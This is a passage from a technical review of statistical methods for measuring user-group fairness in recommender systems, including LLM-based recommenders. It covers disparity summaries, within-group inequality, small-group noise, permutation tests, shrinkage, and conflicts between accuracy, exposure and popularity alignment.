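Guo and colleagues read this growth as a sign of more serious unfairness, but the recommendations are the same at every stage and only the grouping of users has changed. By the averaging argument, the gap could not have shrunk, and some of the growth would appear even if the attributes were irrelevant, since smaller groups have noisier averages. The reported AUC gap on BlackFriday did shrink, from 0.297 with five attributes to 0.247 with six, which suggests that the two figures come from different model runs or different rules for leaving out small groups. The growth from a gender gap of 0.016 does show that checking gender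 alone could miss a problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is thirty times as bad as it looked.

Identifying the groups helps in reducing unfairness. When Guo and colleagues re-ranked the lists of the worst-served tenth of groups, the MRR gap measured by the search for DeepFM on MovieLens fell from 0.577 to 0.396.

### Absolute and relative disparity

Rampisela and colleagues compared the summaries on the same recommendations. They prompted four language models of similar size (GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) to recommend films, job titles and music artists. The tests covered 620 users of MovieLens in 12 groups, 523 users of JobRec (a log of job applications) in 36 groups, and 16,611 users of LFM-1B (Last.fm listening records) in 29 groups.

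Each prompt listed up to ten items from the user's history, gave up to ten later choices as examples of good recommendations, and asked for ten more. A second version of the prompt also described the user by the three attributes that defined the groups. The researchers counted a recommendation as correct if its name was similar enough to that of an item the user had chosen. They computed the summaries on both NDCG and precision, with similar results.

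The two versions of the prompt mostly led to similar accuracy and fairness. Ministral on LFM-1B was the main exception. The larger differences came from the choice of summary, as GLM and Qwen show on LFM-1B with the history-only prompt:

| | GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall NDCG | 0.462 | 0.241 | |
| Largest gap | 0.604 | 0.525 | Qwen |
| Standard deviation | 0.149 | 0.117 | Qwen |
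| Mean pairwise difference | 0.138 | 0.125 | Qwen |
| Gini index | 0.162 | 0.262 | GLM |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.363 | 0.510 | GLM |
| Worst quarter | 0.240 | 0.090 | GLM |

Qwen's scores vary less between groups because nearly all the groups score low. The worst-served quarter of groups did about as well with GLM as the average user did with Qwen, so Qwen's smaller spread is weak evidence that it treats those groups more fairly. When the prompt also described the user, Qwen had both the lowest standard deviation (0.091) and the lowest accuracy (0.198) of any run on the dataset.

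GLM's job recommendations are a similar reason for caution. When the prompt included the attributes, their accuracy and largest gap both decreased. The standard deviation fell from 0.093 to 0.023, but the Gini index barely changed, from 0.828 to 0.834.

Relative summaries also have a drawback, because their results depend on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Suppose one service has hit rates of 20% and 10% for two groups, and another has 60% and 40%. The coefficient of variation of the hit rates is 0.33 for the first service and 0.20 for the second, so the second looks fairer. The miss rates are 80% and 90% for the first service and 40% and 60% for the second, with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.20, so now the first looks fairer. Absolute summaries give the same answer either way. Reporting one absolute summary, one relative summary and the worst quarter would expose most of these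 reversals, but the result would no longer be a single number.

### Differences inside the groups

Every summary so far starts from group averages, which can leave out most of the variation between individuals. Suppose that every listener in the opening example either finds the target in first place or misses it, so that 20% have a reciprocal rank of 1 and the rest have 0. The variance across individuals is then 0.16. Differences between groups account for only 0.01 of this, and differences within groups account for the other 0.15, or 94%. Closing every group gap would leave the within-group variance nearly unchanged.

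The Atkinson index splits inequality in a similar way. For scores $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, the version Rampisela used is

$$\mathrm{Atk} = 1 - \frac{1}{\bar{x}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sqrt{x_i}\right)^{2},$$

which is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 as one person gets everything. The index for individuals then satisfies

$$1 - \mathrm{Atk}_{\text{individual}} = (1-\mathrm{Atk}_{\text{between}})(1-\mathrm{Atk}_{\text{within}}).$$

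In the all-or-nothing example, the individual index is 0.80, the between-group part is 0.20 and the within-group part is 0.75. The between-group part depends on how scores vary within the groups. It would be 0.067 if everyone within each group had the same score and the four group averages were unchanged.

Real recommendations show the same pattern more strongly. For GLM on MovieLens, Rampisela and colleagues report a disparity of 0.636 for individuals and 0.015 between the 12 groups, which implies about 0.63 within them. They split GLM's results this way for every combination of attributes on each dataset. Between-group disparity generally grew as they added attributes, while within-group disparity stayed about the same and was always larger. This held even for the job data, which had about one group for every 15 users.

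In a few cases, the within-group standard deviation was, counterintuitively, slightly higher than the standard deviation across all individuals. This is probably because Rampisela weights each group's standard deviation by the group's share of the total score, so well-served groups count for more. In the all-or-nothing example, the weighted within-group standard deviation is 0.42, compared with 0.40 across individuals.

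It is harder to say how much of this within-group disparity is unfair. If a system gave every user the same 20% chance of finding the target, its individual Gini index would be 0.80, because some users would be lucky and others not. High individual scores are therefore weaker evidence of unfairness than they appear, though they do show that a small gap between groups is little guide to any one member's experience.

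Privacy rules often make sensitive attributes unavailable, so it would be useful if individual disparity could stand in for group disparity. Rampisela and colleagues ranked the eight runs on each dataset by both kinds of measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. No individual measure consistently reached a τ of 0.9 with any group measure. The Gini and Atkinson indices picked the same fairest run for groups as for individuals on all three datasets, so the individual versions may help identify the fairest run when attributes are missing, but not rank the others.

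*Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), a later study, looks at individual users without groups. Across seven recommenders and four datasets, it also found that absolute and relative summaries disagree. On one dataset of short videos, ItemKNN found a hidden video for only 4% of users, fewer than any other recommender. It had the lowest standard deviation of NDCG across users but the highest Gini index.

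The study proposes a measure that multiplies the difference in recommendation quality between each pair of users by the similarity of their histories, then averages over all pairs. The idea is that people with similar tastes should get equally good lists, while people with different tastes may not be comparable. This doesn't solve the problem with weak recommenders, since ItemKNN had the best score on the new measure too. Listeners in groups A and B also mostly play different songs, so the measure would give little weight to the gap between the groups, even though the difference in taste follows age. A group with unusual tastes could be badly served without affecting the result much.

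### Averages over attributes and over metrics

A simpler way to get one score is to compute a gap for each attribute and average the gaps. In the opening example, both single-attribute gaps are zero, so the average is zero and misses the 0.20 gap. Averaging also dilutes gaps that do show up in a single attribute. If the age gap is 0.30 and the gender gap is 0.02, the average is 0.16. Adding a third attribute with no gap lowers it to 0.11, so an operator could improve the score by adding irrelevant attributes. Averaging can also give a gap too much weight when attributes overlap. Most students are young, for example, so a gap that affects students may count under both age and occupation.

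A single score may combine different kinds of unfairness. *Investigating User-Side Fairness in Outcome and Process for Multi-Type Sensitive Attributes* (2025) compared behavioural attributes such as activity, demographic attributes such as age and gender, and psychological attributes such as curiosity. It found on four datasets that unfairness can take different forms for different types of attribute. Reporting a separate gap for each attribute would preserve these differences, and the intersectional gap could be reported alongside them.

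Recommenders that learn from group data must also choose between learning about each combination of groups separately and pooling the data by group. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) studies this choice in systems that learn by trying recommendations and observing the responses. Separate learning leaves less data for each combination, because $G$ overlapping groups can have up to $2^G$ combinations. Pooling avoids this but loses whatever is specific to a combination. In simulations with book and board-game ratings, pooling could be preferable when combinations had similar tastes to their groups, while separate learning did better when combinations within the same group liked different items. The opening example is an extreme case of such differences within a group. If younger women and older men liked one set of songs and everyone else another, data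 pooled by gender or by age would show no difference in taste.

Averaging different metrics also makes the result depend on their units. Under System 1, groups A and B differ by 0.311 in MRR and by 7.2 percentage points in URP. The average of the two gaps is 3.76 if URP is in percentage points and 0.19 if it is a fraction, and neither number is meaningful.

Metrics without units still have different typical sizes, which is why Chia and colleagues warned against adding them. Guo and colleagues reported five gaps for Wide&Deep on MovieLens, and the MRR gap makes up 42% of their total while the URP gap makes up 5%. On LFM360K the diversity gap is 0.00045, so doubling it would change the average of the five gaps by less than 0.0001. Three of the five metrics (AUC, MRR and NDCG) measure accuracy, so the average counts accuracy three times.

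Averaging ranks avoids the differences in scale, but it can change which model appears least fair. On MovieLens, DeepFM has the largest average gap of the four models, while FGCNN has the worst average rank when the models are ranked from fairest to least fair on each metric.

Even when metrics are well scaled, their average doesn't show whether the same group is worst served on all of them. The average gap could be identical whether one group has the worst accuracy, variety and popularity alignment or three different groups each come last on one metric. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to list the worst-served group for each metric, which the search by Guo and colleagues already provides.

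Some recent work reports both an average and an extreme. For each group of items, *UFO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the difference between the group's share of the recommendations and its share of users' histories, then reports the average size of these differences and the gap between the highest and the lowest. The same two measures would work for user groups. In the opening example, the groups are on average 0.10 away from the overall MRR, and the highest and lowest are 0.20 apart. If 18 more groups all scored exactly 0.20, the average distance would fall to about 0.02 while the extremes stayed 0.20 apart, a sign that the problem was concentrated in a few groups.

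## Small groups and chance differences

Every group average in these comparisons depends partly on chance. A system may rank a listener's target song first in one test and miss it in the next. These chance differences nearly cancel out in a group of thousands, but they can dominate the average of a group of ten. The largest group gap compares the highest average with the lowest, so it can be wide even when a system treats everyone alike.

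### How wide a gap chance produces

The standard error of a group's average is the standard deviation of its members' scores divided by the square root of their number. It measures how far the average typically strays from its long-run value. Even when several groups share the same long-run value and standard error, chance spreads their averages apart. If the averages roughly follow a bell curve, the expected range between the highest and lowest is 1.13 standard errors for 2 groups and 3.26 for 12. The range grows because an extra group can set a new highest or lowest average but cannot narrow the existing range.

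Splitting the same users into more groups also makes each group smaller, which raises the standard error. For example, take 372 listeners from group B, who all have the same kind of taste and get the same kind of list from System 1. Their reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of 0.246. Now sort them into equal groups by something irrelevant, such as their month of birth:

| Number of groups | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
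|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners per group | 186 | 93 | 62 | 31 |
| Standard error | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| Expected range, in standard errors | 1.13 | 2.06 | 2.53 | 3.26 |
| Expected largest gap in MRR | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.144 |

With 12 groups, the gap due to chance is larger than group B's whole MRR of 0.106.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the range, mean absolute deviation and variance of group averages all overstate the true disparity between groups on average. A model tested on 40 languages and 15 age groups could therefore look less fair by language than by age even when the true disparities are equal.

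Chance could account for the whole film gap that Rampisela and colleagues report for GLM-4, their most accurate model on MovieLens. Its NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.33 across users, and the median size of the 12 groups is 31. If every group had 31 users, the expected gap from chance alone would be

$$3.26 \times \frac{0.33}{\sqrt{31}} \approx 0.19.$$

The reported gap is 0.188.

This is only an illustration, because the real groups range from 2 to 279 users. The smallest group probably widens the gap expected by chance. About 62% of users scored zero, so two users picked at random both score zero 39% of the time. If both users in the smallest group score zero, the largest gap is at least the overall average of 0.231, because the best-served group cannot score below that average.

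The F-statistic, which uses the actual group sizes, leads to the same conclusion. It is around 1 when groups differ only by chance, and GLM's value is 0.468. None of the eight MovieLens runs reaches 1.8, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. All eight Last.fm runs exceed the equivalent threshold of about 1.5, so chance is a poor explanation there. These thresholds assume normally distributed scores, and these scores are not, so borderline values mean little. GLM may still serve some MovieLens groups worse than others, but with 620 users a moderate disparity would be hard to distinguish from none.

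### What a minimum group size does

Some researchers drop groups below a certain size. Guo and colleagues tried this on the MRR gaps of four recommenders, alongside a full enumeration of the groups. These are the results for Wide&Deep:

| Size filter | BlackFriday | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | 0.815 | 0.482 |
| 0.002 (about 12 users) | 0.473 | not tested |
| 0.005 (about 30 users) | 0.030 | 0.223 |
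| 0.01 (about 60 users) | not tested | 0.198 |

The paper's wording of the threshold is ambiguous. It describes the filter as removing groups with less than θ "percent" of the users, with θ set to 0.005, for example. Taken literally, 0.005% of BlackFriday's 5,889 users is less than one person, so the filter would do nothing. The large drop in the gap makes sense only if 0.005 is a fraction, meaning half a percent of users. The paper also uses a 0.001 filter with every method, including full enumeration, and the same doubt applies there. That filter probably removed groups of fewer than six users. With 8,820 possible groups for 5,889 users, many groups must be tiny, and if single-person groups had counted, one would almost certainly have scored 1 and another 0.

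Neither 0.815 nor 0.030, the two ends of the BlackFriday column, is a good estimate of unfairness. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, the highest and lowest of a hundred groups of six would differ by about 0.68 by chance, so much of the 0.815 could be noise. The 0.030 is smaller than the 0.035 gap between men and women in the same data, but dividing all the users into finer groups cannot shrink the gap. Unless the two figures come from different model runs, the filter removed users whose scores affect the gap.

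The filter also changes which model looks fairest. On BlackFriday, DeepFM has the smallest gap of the four models under full enumeration (0.701) but the second largest with the 0.005 filter (0.086). DCN has the smallest filtered gap, 0.015.

Some gaps remain even without the small groups. On LFM360K, which has 260,000 users, the 0.005 filter keeps only groups of at least 1,300 people, but the Wide&Deep gap falls only from 0.205 to 0.172. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so each group's mean has a standard error of at most 0.014. With at most 200 such groups, chance would separate the best and worst by less than 0.08. The 0.172 gap is therefore much better evidence of unequal service than the larger gap on BlackFriday.

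### Allowing for chance

Resampling users gives a margin of error for one group's average, or for the gap between two groups chosen in advance:

1. From each group, draw as many users as it has, at random and with replacement, so that some users appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the group averages and the gap.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
4. Report the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results.

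With 31 listeners in each of groups A and B, the interval around System 1's gap of 0.311 would run from about 0.17 to 0.46. It excludes zero, so 31 listeners per group are enough to detect a gap of this size.

Resampling should be done by user. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) studied speech recognition with 4,282 recordings of only 105 speakers in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence that race and gender interacted in their effect on error rates. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, that evidence disappeared. A recommender test with several target items per user could mislead in the same way if it treats those items as independent.

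Resampling gives unreliable intervals for tiny groups. If both members of a group of two score zero, every resample scores zero and the interval has zero width. Herlihy and colleagues got reliable intervals by estimating the variance from all groups together and dividing it by each group's size. With a pooled standard deviation of 0.33, a group of two has a margin of about ±0.46.

Resampling also fails for summaries of many groups, because it adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance and computed 95% intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 trials, none of the ordinary intervals contained the true value of zero, but more than 99% did after a correction for both layers of noise.

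A permutation test is better suited to the largest gap. It asks how often a gap this wide would appear if group membership had nothing to do with the scores:

1. Compute the largest gap for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the users, keeping each group's size the same.
3. Compute the largest gap for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat $B$ times, for example 10,000, and count the shuffles whose gap is at least as wide as the real one.
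5. Report $p = (1 + \text{count})/(1 + B)$. A small value means that chance rarely produces such a gap.

The test automatically accounts for the number of groups, their unequal sizes and the many users who score zero. But tiny groups widen the shuffled gaps, so the test may miss a real difference between two large groups. Running it again with the F-statistic instead of the largest gap would help, because the F-statistic gives tiny groups little weight.

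The analyst can also compare the observed gap with a chance range, provided that both involve the same number of groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report that an early draft of *AgentFairBench* used unequal numbers. They test whether language-model agents make different hiring, lending and medical triage decisions when only a person's name changes, using six types of name that signal race and gender. In the draft, they divided the range across the six types by the difference between two runs on identical input, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial disparity. But the expected range of six draws is 2.53 standard deviations and that of two draws is 1.13, so even if names made no difference, the ratio would be about 2.25 for six groups and 2.89 for 12.

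The correction compares the six-way range with the six-way range that repeated runs would produce by chance. Of 40 results, 32 exceeded the noise level under the original comparison and ten did under the corrected one. Those ten came from settings where the model answered almost identically every time, which left hardly any noise to compare with.

Morla and colleagues also point out that some permutation tests cannot detect group differences. In their design, the same profile appears under all six names, so shuffling the names within a profile never changes the range of its scores, and a test on that range can never find a difference. They still shuffle the names but test the range of the six group averages, which can change. Shuffling group labels among a recommender's users avoids the problem because it changes who is in each group.

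Rerunning a recommender is not enough to measure its noise. Rampisela and colleagues switched off the randomness in their language models, so a second run should give the same lists, and the difference between runs should be zero. The chance gap of about 0.19 between groups would remain, because it comes from which users happen to be in each group and which items the test hides.

### Shrinking small groups towards the mean

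Resampling and permutation tests measure the noise in a group's average, while shrinkage tries to reduce it. It moves each average towards the overall mean, and moves the averages of small groups furthest:

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}\,(\bar{s}_g - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of scores among users, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the groups' long-run averages. To estimate $\tau^2$, the analyst takes the variance of the observed group averages and subtracts the part due to chance, which is the mean of $\sigma^2/n_g$ over the groups. If the result is negative, the analyst sets the estimate to zero.

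Suppose $\mu$ is 0.23, $\sigma$ is 0.33 and $\tau$ is 0.05. A group of two that scored 0 gets an estimate of 0.22, because two users provide little evidence of how well the system serves people like them. A group of 279 that scored 0.15 gets 0.16. For GLM's film recommendations, the observed variance of the group averages is about 0.003, but the group of two alone adds about 0.0045 to the variance expected from chance. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is therefore zero, and every group's estimate shrinks to the overall mean.

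Herlihy and colleagues tested shrinkage on records of 73,988 hospital admissions. They estimated a model's performance for 32 groups from samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the results on all the records. Three kinds of shrinkage were substantially more accurate than plain averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own version shrinks each group's estimate towards what the group's attributes predict, so the estimate for a small group of older working women also uses the results for women, older people and workers.

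Shrinkage works better for estimating each group's average than for estimating the largest gap between groups. Shrunk averages vary less than the true averages, so the largest gap between them tends to understate the true disparity.

### Harm to the smallest groups

Filters and shrinkage can both hide harm to the people a fairness test is supposed to protect. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no disadvantaged group should face a lower standard of fairness than others. They object to the population weighting in the measure by Kearns and colleagues, which counts a 0.70 accuracy gap as 0.007 for a group with 1% of the data and 0.14 for one with 20%. An operator could then improve its score by collecting less data on a badly served group. A size filter has the same effect more abruptly, since it may give full protection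 to a group of 30 and none to a group of 29. Merging small groups into an "other" category is no better if their members have little in common.

One defence of dropping the smallest groups is that they cannot provide evidence of unfairness. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be before a test could show that a classifier disadvantages it. If the classifier rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected. By the same standard, a MovieLens group would need about eight members, all scoring zero. A filter that drops a group of two therefore hides no finding about it, but it does hide the fact that the group was too small to test. Listing every group with its size and margin of error would make that clear.

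Conclusions about such groups depend on the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues set a minimum standard for every group and describe two rules. Under the optimist's rule, a system passes unless the data show that some group falls below the standard. Under the pessimist's rule, it passes only if the data show that every group meets it. Suppose the standard is a hit rate of 30%, and a group of 31 users has a hit rate of 38%. With their margin of 1.64 standard errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 52%, so the group passes the optimist's rule and fails the pessimist's. With 279 users and the same hit rate, it passes both.

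The pessimist's rule rewards an operator for collecting more data, which answers the complaint about incentives. It seems the better choice for job recommendations, where a mistake can cost someone an opportunity, but a film service with hundreds of tiny groups could never pass it. (The simple margin also fails for very small groups. Two hits out of two would give a margin of zero and pass. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian estimate when the counts are low.)

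The argument for shrinkage is that it gives more accurate estimates on average, but it can make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. In the earlier example of gaps that cancel, older women scored 0.10, although women and older people both averaged 0.20. If there were only a few older women, shrinkage towards either average would raise their estimate towards 0.20 and hide most of the gap.

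The only real remedy is more data, which an operator can sometimes get without finding more users. Hiding several items per user instead of one, or repeating the test over several months, would give a more stable estimate of how well the system serves those particular users.

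## Why the metrics conflict

The metrics rank the music service's two systems in opposite orders. System 1 gives every listener the four hits and one random niche song. System 2 keeps that list for group A but gives group B one hit followed by four niche songs, the same mix that group B plays.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MRR gap between the groups | 0.311 | 0.357 |
| Exposure gap (ETV, counting songs) | 0 | 0.60 |
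| Group B's popularity misalignment (URP) | +7.2 points | 0 |

System 1 does better on the first two rows and System 2 on the third. The conflict between exposure and alignment is arithmetic, so no recommender can avoid it. The conflict between MRR and alignment depends on how well the recommender can predict what group B wants.

### Same lists or matching lists

Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the share of hits in each group's histories, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the share of hits in its lists, counting every slot equally. The difference between the histories splits into three parts:

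$$h_A - h_B = (h_A - \ell_A) + (\ell_A - \ell_B) + (\ell_B - h_B).$$

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

$$|h_A - h_B| \;\le\; \underbrace{|h_A - \ell_A|}_{\text{A's misalignment}} + \underbrace{|\ell_A - \ell_B|}_{\text{exposure gap}} + \underbrace{|\ell_B - h_B|}_{\text{B's misalignment}}.$$

In the example, the left side is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If both groups' lists match their histories, the exposure gap must be at least 0.6. If both groups get the same lists, their misalignments must add up to at least 0.6. All three terms can be zero only when the two groups' histories contain the same share of hits.

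For System 1 the three terms are 0, 0 and 0.6, and for System 2 they are 0, 0.6 and 0. Both systems reach the minimum, and so does any system that keeps group A's list and gives group B two or three hits. The operator can choose where the 0.6 goes but cannot reduce it. (It is easy to do worse. If the groups swapped their System 2 lists, the total would be 1.8.)

The same bound applies to the metrics in the table. ETV compares the groups song by song, so it is never smaller than the gap in the share of hits. In System 2, ETV equals that gap. Every 10 percentage points of hits add 1.2 points to a list's average popularity, so a misalignment of 0.6, or 60 percentage points, gives a URP of 7.2 points.

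The bound holds only if the exposure gap and the misalignments weight slots in the same way. With the logarithmic discount applied throughout, System 2's exposure gap is 0.53 and its misalignments are 0.07 for group A and 0.14 for group B. The total is 0.74, which is above the bound of 0.6. If the misalignments are instead counted by slot without the discount, both are zero and the total is only 0.53.

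UPD, which compares distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can also make the conflict look milder than it is. Suppose everyone gets three hits and two niche songs. The share of hits is then 0.2 too low for group A and 0.4 too high for group B, so the total mismatch is still 0.6. But the two UPDs add up to only 0.16, compared with 0.28 for System 1. For small differences the divergence behaves like a squared distance, so splitting a mismatch between two groups shrinks the total. The square root of the divergence obeys the triangle inequality, and its total over the two groups is 0.54 here and 0.53 for System 1.

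How much the metrics conflict depends on how much the groups' tastes differ. A service can match each listener's history and give two listeners with the same history the same list, whatever their ages. Exposure would still differ between age groups, but only because of taste. That may be acceptable for songs but not for jobs.

The conflict also shrinks as recommendations feed back into users' histories. Once System 1's recommendations have raised the share of hits in group B's plays to half, the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though nobody's list has improved.

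### Matching lists or finding the song

Moving from System 1 to System 2 lowers the MRR of group B, the worse-served group, from 0.106 to 0.060. The lists differ only in places two to four, where System 2 has niche songs instead of hits. Each hit has a 5% chance of being a group B listener's target, compared with 0.8% for each niche song. Group A's MRR stays at 0.417, so the gap between the groups widens from 0.311 to 0.357 and the ratio grows from about 4 to about 7. The conflict therefore arises whether the analyst uses absolute gaps, relative gaps or the worst group's score.

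It does depend on the assumption that the recommender knows nothing about which niche songs a listener likes. Suppose it can narrow each listener's possible niche targets from 100 songs to $m$, all equally likely. Then group B's MRR is

$$\text{System 1: } 0.104 + \frac{0.16}{m}, \qquad \text{System 2: } 0.05 + \frac{1.027}{m}.$$

The two are equal at $m = 16$. Below that, System 2 improves both alignment and MRR.

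The break-even point is 16 niche candidates because each then has a chance of $0.8/16 = 5\%$, the same as a hit. Swapping one for the other then makes no difference at any position, so NDCG and the hit rate have the same break-even point. In general, replacing hits with niche songs improves accuracy when a group's niche share divided by the number of niche candidates exceeds its hit share divided by the number of hits.

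Below 16, System 2 can do better still by moving its one hit from first place to last. URP ignores order, so this doesn't affect alignment:

| Niche candidates per listener | Group A | Group B, System 1 | Group B, System 2 | Group B, System 2 with the hit last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.417 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| 16 | 0.419 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 0.422 | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.218 |
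| 4 | 0.427 | 0.144 | 0.307 | 0.427 |

With four candidates, the recommender ranks group B's favourites as accurately as it ranks popular items, and the two groups have the same MRR. Both groups' lists also match their histories, so the only remaining difference is the exposure gap of 0.6.

Alignment can still reduce accuracy slightly. With eight candidates, the most accurate list for group B is five niche songs and no hits, which scores 0.228, compared with 0.218 for the best aligned list. A recommender optimized only for accuracy fills the list with whichever kind of song has the better chance per song, so it tends to exaggerate a group's main taste.

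The two conflicts differ in whether they would remain if a recommender always knew the target. Such a recommender could put the target first and choose the other four songs so that the list matched the listener's history. Both groups would then have an MRR of 1 and no misalignment, but the exposure gap would still be 0.6. The conflict between MRR and alignment therefore comes from limited knowledge. It still matters because people's choices are partly unpredictable and no real recommender comes close to perfect knowledge.

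### Conflicts between models, and noise

Guo and colleagues compared the fairness gaps of four recommenders and found that none was fairest on every metric. They conclude that choosing a different model can hardly improve all the metrics at once. Their example is the BlackFriday shopping data, on which DeepFM has the smallest URP gap (0.0591) but the largest AUC gap (0.2823).

But DeepFM also has the smallest MRR gap on that dataset, and the four models rank in the same order on MRR as on URP. If anything, the example suggests that popularity alignment and MRR can go together.

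Guo and colleagues also report that the MRR gap is negatively correlated with the AUC gap on all four datasets, and positively correlated with the NDCG gap. The gaps they published from a full enumeration of the groups give these correlations:

| Correlation across the four models | MovieLens | LFM360K | BlackFriday | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR gap and NDCG gap | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
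| MRR gap and AUC gap | −0.34 | 0.49 | −0.97 | −0.08 |
| MRR gap and URP gap | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| AUC gap and URP gap | 0.42 | −0.06 | −0.99 | −0.57 |

Only the first row is consistent, which is no surprise, since MRR and NDCG both reward a target near the top of a short list. In the second row, the correlation on LFM360K is positive, contrary to what Guo and colleagues say. (The gaps found by their faster search algorithm give the opposite sign on three of the four datasets.)

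Each of these correlations is calculated from only four models, so it must be above about 0.95 or below about −0.95 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only the BlackFriday correlations reach it. Even those are weaker evidence than they seem, because two unrelated rankings of four models are exact opposites one time in 24, and five metrics on four datasets allow 40 comparisons. On LFM360K, the four models' URP gaps are almost identical, so correlations with those gaps depend mostly on rounding.

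Tiny groups add more noise. On BlackFriday, the correlation between the AUC and URP gaps is −0.99 with full enumeration. Dropping groups of fewer than about 12 users changes it to 0.73, and dropping groups of fewer than about 30 changes it to −0.76. Under the stricter filter, DeepFM goes from the smallest URP gap to the largest, and Wide&Deep replaces it as the model with the smallest URP gap and the largest AUC gap.

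A more informative experiment would change one system's lists to improve one metric and measure the effect on the others. Guo and colleagues came close when they re-ranked the lists of the worst-served groups, which narrowed DeepFM's MRR gap on MovieLens and reduced its URP gap from 0.0594 to 0.0525. But they appear to have re-ranked separately for each metric, and they don't report how re-ranking for URP affected MRR.

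### Trading accuracy for alignment

Research on calibration makes exactly this kind of change, though it usually averages over all users instead of comparing groups. According to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, most methods take the top items from an ordinary recommender, typically 100 of them, and choose the list $L$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Rel}(L) - \lambda\, D(L),$$

where $\mathrm{Rel}$ is the total predicted relevance of the items, $D$ measures the mismatch between the list and the user's history, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on alignment.

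For group B, take $\mathrm{Rel}$ as the sum of each song's chance of being the target, with all 100 niche songs as candidates, and $D$ as UPD. As $\lambda$ rises, the best list moves step by step from System 1's to System 2's:

| Hits in group B's list | Best from $\lambda$ = | Group B's MRR | MRR gap | Group B's URP | Gap in share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (System 1) | 0 | 0.106 | 0.311 | +7.2 points | 0 |
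| 3 | 0.21 | 0.095 | 0.322 | +4.8 points | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.081 | 0.336 | +2.4 points | 0.4 |
| 1 (System 2) | 0.55 | 0.060 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.6 |

The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the units of $\mathrm{Rel}$ and $D$. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, $\lambda = 0.6$ would give group B two hits instead of one. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that most studies try a range of values and that how to choose one remains an open problem.

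Schirmer and colleagues tested a different approach, SPREE, on a transformer that predicts each user's next choice. It works inside the trained model:

1. Feed the model artificial histories made only of popular items and others made only of niche items.
2. Subtract the model's average internal state for the first kind from its average state for the second. The result is a direction that points from popular items towards niche ones.
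3. Estimate, for each real user, whether the recommendations are too popular or too obscure, and by how much.
4. Shift the model's internal state for that user along the direction, or against it, in proportion to the estimate.

At the strongest setting that lowered NDCG by no more than 10%, SPREE reduced misalignment (PCE) by 4% on Foursquare, 16% on the smaller MovieLens dataset, and 9% on both the larger MovieLens dataset and RateBeer. Across settings, it largely preserved NDCG on Foursquare and the smaller MovieLens dataset and slightly raised it on RateBeer. This is modest evidence that alignment can improve somewhat with little loss of NDCG.

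Pushing every user towards niche items by the same amount worked much worse. It raised PCE by 143% on Foursquare and 106% on the smaller MovieLens dataset, and lowered it only on the larger one, by 10%. Boosting items that a user had already chosen improved alignment on all four datasets but steadily reduced NDCG on all except Foursquare, where people often return to the same places.

Schirmer and colleagues point out that their method works only if the model places items of suitable popularity close to the user's position in its internal map. This condition corresponds to the break-even point in the music example. A model can align a niche listener's list with little loss of accuracy if it can already identify the niche songs close to that listener's taste.

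SPREE also left the average popularity of all recommendations almost unchanged, so it mainly moved popular items from some users' lists to others'. By the triangle inequality, lists that match different histories more closely must eventually differ more from each other. So if tastes vary with age or gender, SPREE would probably widen the exposure gap between those groups. Schirmer and colleagues report only averages over users, so their results can't confirm this.

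Averages can hide a serious loss for one group. In the music example, System 2 lowers NDCG averaged over all listeners by about 10%, from 0.322 to 0.289, but the whole loss falls on group B, whose NDCG halves from 0.131 to 0.066. A rule that caps the average loss at 10% therefore doesn't protect any one group from a much larger loss. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that calibration may also leave some users with less accurate lists, or even with no better alignment, and they describe its effect on individual users as largely unexplored. The field test found no loss of clicks, but its overall click rate could hide the same kind of loss.

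### When both metrics improve together

*Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* reports improvements in both alignment and accuracy. Its method, FairLRM, adds to a language model's prompt whether the user mostly chooses popular or niche items, along with a request for more of that kind. The study measures misalignment by mean rank miscalibration (MRMC), where lower is better. MRMC compares the popularity mix of the list with the user's at every length up to ten and expresses the mismatch as a fraction of the mismatch for an empty list.

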